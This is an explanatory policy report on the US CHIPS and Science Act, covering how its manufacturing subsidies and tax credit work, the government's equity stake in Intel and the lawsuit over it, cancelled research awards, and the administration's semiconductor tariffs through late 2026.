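# The CHIPS and Science Act and the return of leading-edge chipmaking to the United States

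## What did the Act pay for, and how were the awards made?

The CHIPS and Science Act subsidises the building of chip factories in the United States and funds chip research. Congress passed it in late July 2022, by 64 votes to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House (ASCE, 2022), and President Joe Biden signed it on 9 August. The Department of Commerce runs the main programmes. By the summer of 2025 the department had awarded $30.9 billion in subsidies to 19 companies, most of it to four of them.

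### Chips, and where they come from

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as "3-nanometre", and newer nodes generally produce faster or more efficient chips. Logic chips process information, while memory chips store it. Leading-edge logic chips are made on the most advanced nodes and include the processors used to train and run AI systems.

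Many American firms design chips without owning a fab. They hire a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The biggest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC. After a wafer leaves the fab, workers cut it up, test the chips and package them. Advanced packaging joins several chips into one closely connected unit. AI processors need it, and it has become a more important way to raise performance as components get harder to shrink.

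American firms lead the world in chip design, but manufacturing moved abroad. The US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, when no fab in the country made leading-edge logic at commercial scale. These industry figures appear in *Semiconductors* (2025), the first in a series of reports on the programme by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), a briefing for members of Congress, gives a similar fall, from 36% in 1990 to 10% in 2020. It attributes the decline to other governments' subsidies, lower running costs abroad, and the fact that many American firms chose to stop making their own chips and buy from foundries, mostly in East Asia.

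The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts the cost gap at up to 40% for leading-edge production. A worldwide chip shortage from 2020 to 2023 hit makers of cars and medical equipment, and made a long-standing worry in Congress urgent.

### The $52.7 billion

Congress authorised a subsidy programme for fabs in a defence act that became law in January 2021. That act permitted the spending but did not provide the money, which Congress appropriated in 2022. Section 102 of U.S. Congress' *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022) lists the appropriations by year, and they add up as follows.

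| Purpose | Total | Budget years |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing incentives | $39.0 billion | 2022–2026 |
| Research and development | $11.0 billion | 2022–2026 |
| Defence fund | $2.0 billion | 2023–2027 |
| International technology security fund | $0.5 billion | 2023–2027 |
| Workforce and education fund | $0.2 billion | 2023–2027 |
| **All** | **$52.7 billion** | |

Nearly half of the manufacturing money, $19 billion, became available at once, and the rest followed at $5 billion a year. Congress earmarked $2 billion of the total for mature nodes, the older processes whose chips still go into cars, medical devices and weapons. In 2024 it directed another $3.5 billion to Secure Enclave, a programme to secure leading-edge chips for defence and intelligence. After Secure Enclave and about $770 million in administrative costs and other required deductions, Commerce had $34.7 billion left for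 direct funding, which companies do not have to repay.

Commerce could also use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. The smaller sum could support that much lending because the federal budget records a loan at its expected cost to the Treasury, not its face value. At those limits, the expected cost would average eight cents per dollar lent.

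The $11 billion for research was to pay for a national semiconductor technology centre, a programme on advanced packaging, up to three manufacturing institutes, and measurement science at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the whole effort. After the change of administration, Commerce cancelled awards worth about $7.8 billion of that money, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

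ASCE gives a different total for the Act, $54.2 billion, which also counts a separate fund for wireless networks. The science half of the Act authorised a much larger sum, about $102 billion for research agencies, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Congressional Update* (2022). Adding this to the $52.7 billion would combine authorised spending with money actually provided, because Congress still had to approve the science money in each year's ordinary budget.

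### The tax credit

The $52.7 billion also excludes the investment tax credit, section 48D of the tax code, which may be the most valuable part of the law for chipmakers. The credit lets a company take a share of the cost of building and equipping a chip plant off its federal tax bill. It is refundable, as the industry association SEMI notes, so a company that owes less tax than the credit is worth gets the difference in cash. Any company whose plant qualifies can claim the credit without competing or negotiating for it.

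*US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the tax credit more important than the $39 billion in grants and loans, though less well known. The figures mostly support this. The median Commerce award covered 14.2% of a project's capital cost, while the credit began at 25% of qualifying costs. Congress raised it to 35% in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025.

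The higher rate applies to property that enters service after 31 December 2025. To qualify for the credit at all, a company must start construction by 31 December 2026. A company that breaks ground in December 2026 can therefore claim 35% even if its fab opens in 2030, but starting a month later would disqualify it. Congress kept this deadline when it raised the rate, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan Push for Semiconductor Credit Extension Expansion*.

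By 27 November 2026 Congress had still not extended the advanced manufacturing investment credit. Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill on 19 November to extend it by five years, and the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, a Korean news report. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat had pledged in August to work for an extension, according to the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*.

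Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants the credit to run to 2032. He argues, as 박 reports, that choosing a site, getting permits and building take years, so a credit companies can count on for a long time will attract more new fabs than a high rate for a short time. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for letting the credit lapse on schedule, as the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI build-out. Gelsinger has a point, at least on timing, because a company without a site and permits can hardly start construction by the end of December. The 35% rate therefore now goes mostly to projects that were already well along.

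### From application to payment

Commerce opened the competition in February 2023 with a notice of funding opportunity, the document that invites applications and sets the terms. It accepted applications for fabs until June 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Foreign companies could apply if they spent the money in the United States, and TSMC and Samsung both applied. Commerce selected the awards described below from 103 applications.

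Officials judged each application on six criteria. They gave most weight to economic and national security, considering, for instance, whether the plant would fill a gap in supply, make a type of chip that comes mainly from Asia, or serve the military. They assessed commercial viability by looking at customers and advance orders, and financial strength by looking at profits, debts and private capital. Technical readiness covered construction plans, suppliers and permits, while workforce development covered hiring, training, safety and services such as parental leave and childcare. The sixth criterion, "broader impacts", covered research spending, investment in the local community, and plans to buy from small or disadvantaged suppliers. GAO found that officials checked applicants' claims by visiting sites, interviewing prospective customers and, in some cases, hiring consultants.

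An applicant that looked likely to succeed signed a non-binding preliminary memorandum of terms. Commerce then examined the company's finances, plans and risks more closely (due diligence) and negotiated the final contract.

The statute set some of the contract's terms. For ten years the company may not materially expand chipmaking in China or other "countries of concern", with exceptions for older kinds of chip. It may not spend the award on dividends or on buying back its own shares, but the statute does not restrict buybacks made with the company's other cash.

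After signing a contract, a company pays for the work itself, and Commerce reimburses it once it proves that it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. The 40 projects had 161 milestones in total, running from November 2024 to October 2033.

Three kinds of date govern the payments, and GAO sets out what happens when a company misses each of them:

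- **Anticipated completion date.** This is when the parties expect the company to reach a milestone. Missing it costs the company nothing.
- **Due date.** A company that has not reached the milestone by this date loses the payment attached to it.
- **Clawback date.** This is the deadline for the whole project. If the company misses it, Commerce may demand back money that it has already paid.

Under the U.S. Code, Commerce may waive parts of the clawback for a delay the company could not foresee or control, provided it tells Congress. A project can therefore run behind its published schedule for a long time without breaking its contract.

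### How much to offer

Commerce wanted each award to be just big enough to get the fab built. Officials estimated how much profit the project would make without an award, counting the investment tax credit, state and local aid, and risks to the business. The award was meant to cover the difference between that estimate and the minimum profit at which the company would go ahead.

Under the program's guideline, direct funding would generally cover 5 to 15% of a project's capital cost, and direct funding and loans together up to 35%. GAO found that awards ranged from 4.6% to 38.8% of capital cost, with a median of 14.2%. One project exceeded 35%, mainly because it had national security value and could not claim the tax credit. Any award above $3 billion for a single project required extra certification and reporting to Congress. Commerce initially made one such award but later reduced it to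 less than $3 billion.

The profit calculation and the guideline are not fully consistent. Awards based only on need could be 2% for one fab and 30% for another. But officials also wanted to keep enough money for projects across the supply chain and to avoid appearing to favour some companies, and both were reasons to give fabs similar percentages.

Samsung shows how the pieces fit. It planned to spend about $37 billion on fabs in Austin and Taylor, Texas, and Commerce awarded it $4.745 billion in direct funding:

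$4.745 billion ÷ $37 billion = 12.8%

That is within the guideline, and it excludes the tax credit, whose value depends on how much of the $37 billion qualifies. At 35%, the credit is worth more than the award if qualifying costs exceed $13.6 billion ($4.745 billion ÷ 0.35), a little over a third of the total. At the old rate of 25%, qualifying costs would have to exceed about $19 billion, or half the total.

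Sizing awards by need gives companies a reason to understate their prospects, which they know better than the government does. Commerce addressed this with an upside-sharing clause, which requires a company to hand over part of a project's profits above an agreed threshold. GAO reports a median threshold of $7.7 billion and a median government share of 22%. On those terms, a project that made $8.7 billion would owe 22% of the extra $1 billion, or $220 million. A company that had badly understated its expected profits to win a larger award would then have to give some of it back.

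Commerce wrote such clauses for 27 of the 40 projects, generally those with more than $150 million in direct funding. It did not expect to collect much, because it set the thresholds well above projected profits. The clauses were meant to encourage honest forecasts. They probably deter gross understatement, but a company that understated its forecast only slightly would stay under the threshold and pay nothing.

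### Who got the money

As of July 2025, Commerce had awarded $30.9 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects. That used up 89% of the money available for direct funding.

| Company | Projects | Direct funding ($ million) | Loans ($ million) | Share of all funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 3 | 6,565 | 5,000 | 31.7% |
| Intel | 6 | 7,865 | – | 21.6% |
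| Micron | 5 | 6,440 | – | 17.7% |
| Samsung | 4 | 4,745 | – | 13.0% |
| Texas Instruments | 3 | 1,610 | – | 4.4% |
| GlobalFoundries | 3 | 1,587 | – | 4.4% |
| SK hynix | 1 | 458 | 500 | 2.6% |
| Twelve others | 15 | 1,668 | – | 4.6% |

The figures come from GAO and predate the August 2025 deal that turned Intel's award into a government shareholding. Intel had the most direct funding, and TSMC ranks first overall only because of its loan.

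The top four companies received 84% of the award money because Commerce gave priority to leading-edge chips. Three of them make leading-edge logic, and Micron makes memory. The Congressional Research Service calculates that about 59% of the award money went to projects for leading-edge logic, about 20% to leading-edge memory, and 10% to current-generation and mature chips. Nearly three quarters of the facility funding went to Arizona, New York and Texas. Commerce's stated goal was at least two new large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs, which required concentrating the money in a few places.

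### Too slow, and too many conditions?

Critics have said that the process was slow and that Commerce burdened it with social conditions, especially on childcare, that have little to do with making chips.

The dates support the charge that Commerce was slow. It took six months after the Act was signed to invite applications, and ten more to reach its first preliminary agreement, with the defence contractor BAE Systems in December 2023. Commerce made its first final award, a small one of $123 million to Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, on 24 September 2024, more than two years after the Act. It then announced the awards to the other 18 companies in nine weeks, between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office.

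Most of the wait came before preliminary terms. Intel, for example, got preliminary terms 19 months after the Act became law and a final award eight months after that. While waiting for preliminary terms, Samsung and TSMC each postponed the opening of a fab, and TSMC gave uncertainty about its award as one reason. Twelve companies that had signed preliminary terms by January 2025 still had no final award in June 2026, though two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had theirs by mid-July.

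According to the Congressional Research Service, with fewer criteria for awards, officials would have less to check and could decide sooner, but they would also take more risk with public money. They would give up some accountability and other things Congress wanted, such as business for small, minority-owned and veteran-owned firms.

Defenders of the conditions can point out that Commerce had to require some commitments to workers and communities. Under the 2021 defence act, a company is not eligible without them, and they must include training and job opportunities for disadvantaged people. That argument is weaker for childcare. GAO reports that Commerce agreed to later amendments that removed childcare requirements from some contracts, which suggests that the department had been free to leave them out.

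In a separate audit, which MeriTalk reported, GAO found that Commerce had relied mainly on risk documents from before the awards and had no documented procedures for monitoring fraud risk afterwards. This weakens the argument that accountability justified the slow checks before the awards.

Still, there is little evidence that the childcare requirement made the process slow. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the reasons companies gave for delaying their projects, childcare was not among them. The reasons included late federal money, shortages of skilled workers, weak customer demand and environmental review, which Congress cut back for many of these projects in 2024.

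## Why did the government take shares in Intel and other companies?

President Donald Trump wanted to scrap the grants. In a speech to Congress on 4 March 2025, he called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing", argued that tariffs would get more fabs built, and asked lawmakers to repeal the Act and use the leftover money to reduce debt. Congress did not repeal it. On 31 March Trump created the Investment Accelerator, an office in the Commerce Department, to run the programme and negotiate better deals than the Biden administration had. Some companies responded by pledging to invest more, while Intel, which was struggling, gave the government shares.

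### The 4% test

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee that "4% or less" of a project's total value seemed a "more appropriate" size for an award. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's earlier guideline was 5 to 15%, and only two of the 40 projects had awards of 5% or less.

A company can meet this test by taking less money or by promising to spend more. TSMC promised more. Its award stayed at about $6.6 billion while its planned investment in Arizona grew from $65 billion to $165 billion:

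$6.6 billion ÷ $65 billion = 10%

$6.6 billion ÷ $165 billion = 4%

TSMC therefore kept its whole award. Trump had already praised its larger plan in the March speech, three months before Lutnick named a figure, so TSMC passed the test without promising anything new. Micron also got below 4% by raising its planned investment, and Commerce gave it another $275 million. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cut or withdrawn.

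The test's weakness is that it counts promised spending. A lower percentage is a better deal for the public only if the company builds the extra fabs and would not have built them anyway.

Samsung had announced no such increase. To keep its full award while bringing it down from 12.8% to 4% of planned investment, it would have had to raise that investment from $37 billion to about $119 billion. Intel would have needed a plan of about $197 billion, nearly twice the roughly $100 billion it was already spending on its American sites, and it had lost $16.6 billion in one quarter of 2024.

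### How the Intel deal came about

Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its $7.865 billion award by March 2025, when the administration put the rest on hold, according to China Money Network's *Intel’s China Ties Drew Trump’s Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026). Some Commerce officials had doubted that the government should fund a "failing incumbent", a former official said. By the end of June, Intel had asked for $850 million that it said it had earned but not yet received.

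Lip-Bu Tan became Intel's chief executive that March. Reuters then reported that Tan had invested in hundreds of Chinese technology firms, some with links to China's military. On 7 August Trump wrote on social media that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Four days later Tan went to the Oval Office to argue that he should keep his job. Trump later said he had asked for 10% of Intel at that meeting.

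Lutnick had been talking for weeks about taking equity, according to two sources cited by Calcalist, and later said that the shares made the exchange "fair". Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* reports that the administration also presented the stake as a matter of national security.

### What each side got

On 22 August 2025, the government agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9% stake, at an average of $20.47 each. Of this money, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS award and $3.2 billion was for its work on Secure Enclave, the defence chip programme.

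The government bought its Intel shares with money it had already awarded the company as grants. Intel's press release called this an $8.9 billion investment. Trump wrote a few days later that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. The government did pay cash, but Intel had expected to get it without giving up any shares.

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, Intel would hand over 274.6 million shares when it received the $5.7 billion, which it did on 27 August. It put the other 158.7 million in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some of those payments never arrive, Commerce still gets half of the shares left in escrow, and Intel cancels the other half.

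The stake is passive. The government gets no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote as Intel's board recommends. It can vote freely on a few matters, such as a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell any shares for the first year, and it may now sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many investors.

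Commerce also received a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. The warrant expires in August 2030, and the government can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%.

In exchange, the government gave up most of its control over how Intel carried out the projects. GAO reports that Commerce removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached. Under the amended contract, all six projects count as complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the amount of the award. Commerce found that Intel had already spent that much, so it deemed the projects complete on the day it amended the contract. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones.

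Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the deal's closing, filed four days after the first, adds that Commerce dropped the profit-sharing clauses and any workforce rules the law did not require. The limits on expanding in China and on using the award for dividends or share buybacks remain, and Commerce may be able to reclaim money if Intel breaks them.

By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion to companies with manufacturing awards. Intel received 60% of that ($7.865 billion) and no longer has any milestones to meet.

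### A return for taxpayers

The best argument for the deal is that it can earn the Treasury a direct return, which an ordinary grant does not. Commerce had never expected to collect much from profit sharing. The shares have risen a great deal in value, though with wide swings. The table shows the value of all 433.3 million shares, including those that began in escrow, at Intel's share price.

| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
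|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (price in the deal) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 30 June 2026 (peak) | $142.35 | $61.7 billion |
| 15 July 2026 | $102.99 | $44.6 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | $59.66 | $25.9 billion |
| 27 November 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion |

The July valuation comes from GAO. *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the peak and the 13 November price, and *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the last price. Intel's shares fell 28.6% on 30 October after the company forecast weak revenue and a long slowdown in personal computer sales.

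Even at the latest price, the stake is worth 2.8 times what the government paid. The gain is unrealized, and selling such a large holding could push the price down. The government's percentage has also shrunk. In August 2026 Intel sold about 242 million new shares at $95 each, raising $23 billion. That sale alone would have cut a 9.9% stake to about 9.4%.

The government gained partly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, whose share of the company shrank when Intel issued stock at a discount. The gain is also weak evidence that the deal helped bring chipmaking back, since Intel's shares could rise because it is building fabs in Ohio or because it has cut spending on them.

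### A bar to selling the foundry

Intel's chief financial officer said that the deal was meant to deter the company from selling its foundry business, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deal's warrant makes a sale expensive by letting the government buy 240.5 million new shares for $20 each if Intel sells control of the foundry. At a share price of $57.40, the government would get a discount of about $9 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders.

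But the size of the penalty depends on the share price. At about $25, roughly the price when Intel signed, the discount would have been only $1.2 billion. At $20 or less, the government would gain nothing by exercising the warrant. The deterrent is therefore weakest when Intel is in trouble, which is when its board would be most tempted to sell.

### Less leverage over building

Intel no longer has to meet milestones, so it can delay its fabs without losing any of the $7.865 billion. The government can do little about delays through its shares, because it is a passive shareholder and has to vote with the board.

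Defenders of the deal can reply that Intel needed cash in 2025 more than instalments years later, because it could not build without money. Intel made a similar point in its release, saying that ending the clawback would give it "permanency of capital". This is a reasonable argument for paying early, but it does not explain why Commerce also dropped the reporting requirement, which had been a small burden on Intel and had let the government track the projects' progress.

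Another drawback, which Intel pointed out to investors, is that by turning its remaining grants into share sales, the company lost the lower operating costs that the grants would have brought. A grant lowers the cost of making chips in the United States, while selling shares only raises money. The Act was meant to offset the higher cost of American production, so the change weakens the award as a subsidy, although Intel can still claim the tax credit.

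### Coercion and favouritism

In November 2026 newly unredacted court documents showed how officials had put the offer to Intel. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's report on them. According to Intel's notes, David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer, warned its chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that the president expected to announce a deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that Intel's directors could refuse, according to a summary prepared for them, but added that "rejection will have consequences" that he could not predict. He also told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

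The minutes of a board meeting describe the terms as "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", but the directors approved the deal two days later.

Scott Lincicome, a vice-president of the Cato Institute, told WIRED that this was plain coercion, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. He fears that companies will start basing decisions on what the government wants rather than what is best for the business. The Congressional Research Service quotes others who worry about favouritism, since the government now owns part of one chipmaker while regulating and subsidising its rivals. Shapiro's remark about customers lends some support to that worry, but it does not show that officials steered any business to Intel.

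The notes are Intel's own record of the calls, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to WIRED. Still, the grants were on hold and the president had called for the chief executive to resign, so the directors could hardly have felt free to refuse.

### Paisner v. Tan

The documents come from a derivative suit, which Intel shareholder Richard Paisner filed on the company's behalf against Lutnick, Commerce and Intel's directors. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) asks the court to declare the contract void and cancel the government's shares.

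Paisner makes three main allegations:

- No law allows the government to acquire shares in Intel, and nothing in the CHIPS Act provides for it.
- The government extorted the shares, and Intel got nothing meaningful in return because it had already earned the money or had a right to it.
- The directors had conflicts of interest. They feared the president, took advice from a law firm that had promised Commerce $100 million of free legal work, and gained control over how the government votes.

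Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, TechSpot reports.

The claim that Intel got nothing in return looks like the weakest of the three. Intel said it had earned $850 million by the end of June 2025, but most of the other $4.8 billion still depended on milestones it might have missed. The deal gave it that money at once and ended the clawback, though these benefits were not necessarily worth 9.9% of the company.

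The challenge to the government's legal authority is more serious. Intel warned investors in August 2025 that a court, Congress or the executive branch could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

No court has ruled on any of these claims. Paisner sued in a Delaware state court in March 2026, and the case moved to federal court in April. On 21 May, Intel and Commerce each asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The hearing is set for 10 December. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. If the judge denies the requests, the case will go ahead without a finding that extortion took place.

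### Shares in smaller companies

Commerce has since made equity a common condition of new awards. GAO found that Commerce began to consider how much equity a company would provide when it set the size of manufacturing awards after July 2025. Three of the five companies that won these awards by mid-July 2026 gave equity. Commerce also took equity in exchange for three awards from the Act's research money.

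| Company | Purpose | Funding | What Commerce gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | Mining, metals and magnets | $277 million, plus a $1.3 billion loan | Equity worth $277 million and warrants worth about $302 million |
| SandboxAQ | AI to develop chipmaking materials | $500 million | Equity |
| I-Pulse | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments | $250 million | Equity |
| Crucible Metals | Metal refinery | $210 million | Equity, from affiliates |
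| xLight | Light source for printing chip patterns | $150 million | Equity |
| Vulcan Elements | Magnets | $50 million | Equity |

USA Rare Earth gave a dollar of equity for each dollar of direct funding, so the government was investing at full price rather than providing a subsidy. Such an investment can help a small firm that struggles to raise money. It does much less for a chipmaker deciding between Arizona and Taiwan, because it doesn't lower the company's costs in Arizona.

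The government does not always take shares in the companies it supports. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to develop optical data links, up to $245 million for Kepler's AI memory and up to $140 million for Multibeam's packaging equipment. It is unclear whether these companies will give up shares. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes the awards as grants that avoid "permanent state ownership", but Commerce's general terms for research awards, published in September 2025, let it demand a return such as equity, warrants, royalties or licences to a company's inventions.

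### The cancelled research awards

Commerce could make these new research awards because it had cancelled $7.8 billion of earlier ones. Of that, $7.4 billion was for Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had chosen to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center.

The centre was meant to give companies and universities shared access to equipment that few could afford alone. Natcast had signed up 200 members and planned three facilities. One in New York would have offered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips. Another in Arizona would have let researchers make and test prototypes.

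In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast it had concluded, after consulting the Justice Department, that the nonprofit's creation broke federal law and that its contract was void. The law, the Government Corporation Control Act, lets an agency set up a corporation to act for it only if Congress has specifically authorised that. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had gone to closing costs such as leases.

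The legal reason applies only to Natcast. In December 2025 Commerce also ended a $285 million award for an institute that was to develop digital models of chip production, and officials told GAO that it did not fit the administration's priorities. Commerce cancelled one of three $100 million awards for advanced packaging in April 2026, and by July it had not decided what to do with the other two.

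These decisions are somewhat at odds with the Intel deal. Commerce read the law strictly when it concluded that it could not create Natcast without clear permission from Congress, but broadly when it took shares in Intel under an Act that, according to Paisner, never mentions them. Its equity stakes in research companies may have a stronger legal basis, because the 2021 defence act directs the technology centre to set up an investment fund with the private sector. However, GAO found that Commerce had set up its version of the fund without involving the private sector.

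GAO mainly criticises Commerce for dismantling the research programme before it had a plan to replace it. Commerce now intends to run the technology centre itself, and it published a new charter in April 2026. A month later it had still not approached the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, though the law gives all three a role in the centre. It also has not publicly explained how its new awards, including about $2 billion in preliminary awards for quantum computing, fit the research programmes that Congress set up.

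GAO estimates that Commerce lost at least two years of planning because of the change of approach. Four years after the Act, Commerce had spent about $507 million of the $11 billion research budget, roughly 5%, mostly on research inside its own standards institute. GAO asked Commerce to produce detailed plans for the technology centre, the packaging programme and an industry advisory committee it had let lapse. Commerce agreed and has until August 2027 to produce them.

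## Can tariffs bring chip factories to the United States?

Trump prefers tariffs on imported chips to grants, with an exemption for companies that build in the United States. The tariffs would make it more expensive to supply the country from abroad, and they would raise money for the Treasury, whereas grants spend it. By early December 2026 the administration had put only a small part of this plan into force.

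### How large the tariff has to be

Tariffs can bring chip factories to the United States only if they outweigh the extra cost of making chips there. TSMC's production costs are 50% higher in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies.

A given tariff rate gives makers of high-margin chips a stronger reason to move production to the United States, because customs charges the tariff on a chip's import value, which includes the maker's profit. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make in Taiwan and $150 in Arizona. If its import value is $200, a 25% tariff comes to $50 and cancels the difference. If its import value is $130, the tariff is $32.50 and Taiwan is still cheaper.

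A tariff exemption for companies that build fabs in the United States can add to the pressure to build there if it also covers the chips they still make abroad. One American fab could then spare a company the tariffs on chips from several foreign fabs.

### Chips inside other products

Most chips enter the United States inside other products. Chips imported on their own were worth $48.1 billion in 2025, about 1.4% of all US imports (Long and Ostertag, *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, ITIF, 2026). In the first half of 2026, the country imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, a category that includes servers (Hsiao, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, 2026). A modern car contains 1,000 to 3,000 chips (ITIF, *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth*, 2026).

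A tariff on loose chips would not cover chips imported inside finished products. It would also put American assembly plants at a disadvantage. A company building servers in Texas would pay the tariff on its imported chips, while a rival in Mexico could install the same chips there and ship the finished servers to the United States without paying it.

The government could tax the whole product instead, but a 25% tariff on a laptop would also tax the screen and the battery. Taxing only the chips inside would be fairer, but importers would have to work out what each chip was worth and where it was made. A chip can also cross the border several times between the fab, the packaging plant and the server factory, so officials would need rules to avoid taxing it more than once.

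### From the investigation to the 25% tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after the Commerce Department investigates. The department opened an investigation into chips, chipmaking equipment and products containing chips in April 2025. That August, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States, but he never imposed that rate. *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that tariffs on chips and servers would work against the country's strength in AI services.

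Lutnick sent Trump the results of the investigation on 22 December. Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), summarises them. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of those it needs. Lutnick recommended a 25% tariff on a "very narrow category" of chips while trade talks continued. After the talks, he recommended a broad tariff at a "significant" rate, with lower tariffs for companies that invest in American chip production.

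The 25% tariff took effect on 15 January. It applies to three customs categories for data-processing machines and their parts, and only to logic chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The chips covered include two AI processors, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*).

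The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, the public sector, and consumer and civil industrial uses outside data centres. These exemptions leave little to tax. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as applying to products "not intended for use in the United States". Importers cannot reclaim the tariff when they re-export chips, so it falls mainly on chips that pass through the country on their way to foreign buyers.

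This tariff gives companies very little reason to build an American fab, because a company pays nothing on chips that go into a large American data centre, wherever it makes them.

### What is in force

The proclamation required Lutnick to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. Commerce had not published that review by 27 August, according to Stan. The same day, Politico reported that officials were considering tariffs on laptops, game consoles and servers, and the data centre exemption might end, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*.

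On 2 September Lutnick promised a "targeted" and "thoughtful" tariff that companies producing in the United States would not pay but others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He did not give a rate, a start date or a list of products, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The data centre exemption, which covers only sites above 100 megawatts, was still under review on 23 October, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026).

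Other tariffs overlap with these. After the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, the administration turned to other laws (TechInsights, *The Evolving U.S. Tariff Regime and Its Implications for the Semiconductor Industry*, 2026). In July it used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices, to put a 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese goods, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). In November the US Trade Representative proposed action against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

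Trump also ordered a 15% tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers and solar panels. Chip-related firms that invest in the United States can get exemptions, according to *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026).

| Measure | Rate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 232 tariff on certain advanced chips | 25%, with exemptions | In force since 15 January |
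| Section 301 tariff on certain Taiwanese goods | 10% | In force since 24 July |
| Polysilicon tariff | 15% | Due to start on 4 December |
| Section 301 action on excess capacity | – | Proposed |
| Broad Section 232 tariff on chips and products containing them | None published | Promised; apparently no order yet |

### The deal with Taiwan

The administration's plan is clearest in the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan reached in January 2026. Under the terms the Commerce Department outlined that month, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chipmaking and other technology, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee at least $250 billion in credit for further investment. A guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if a borrower cannot, so the two sums do not add up to $500 billion of factories.

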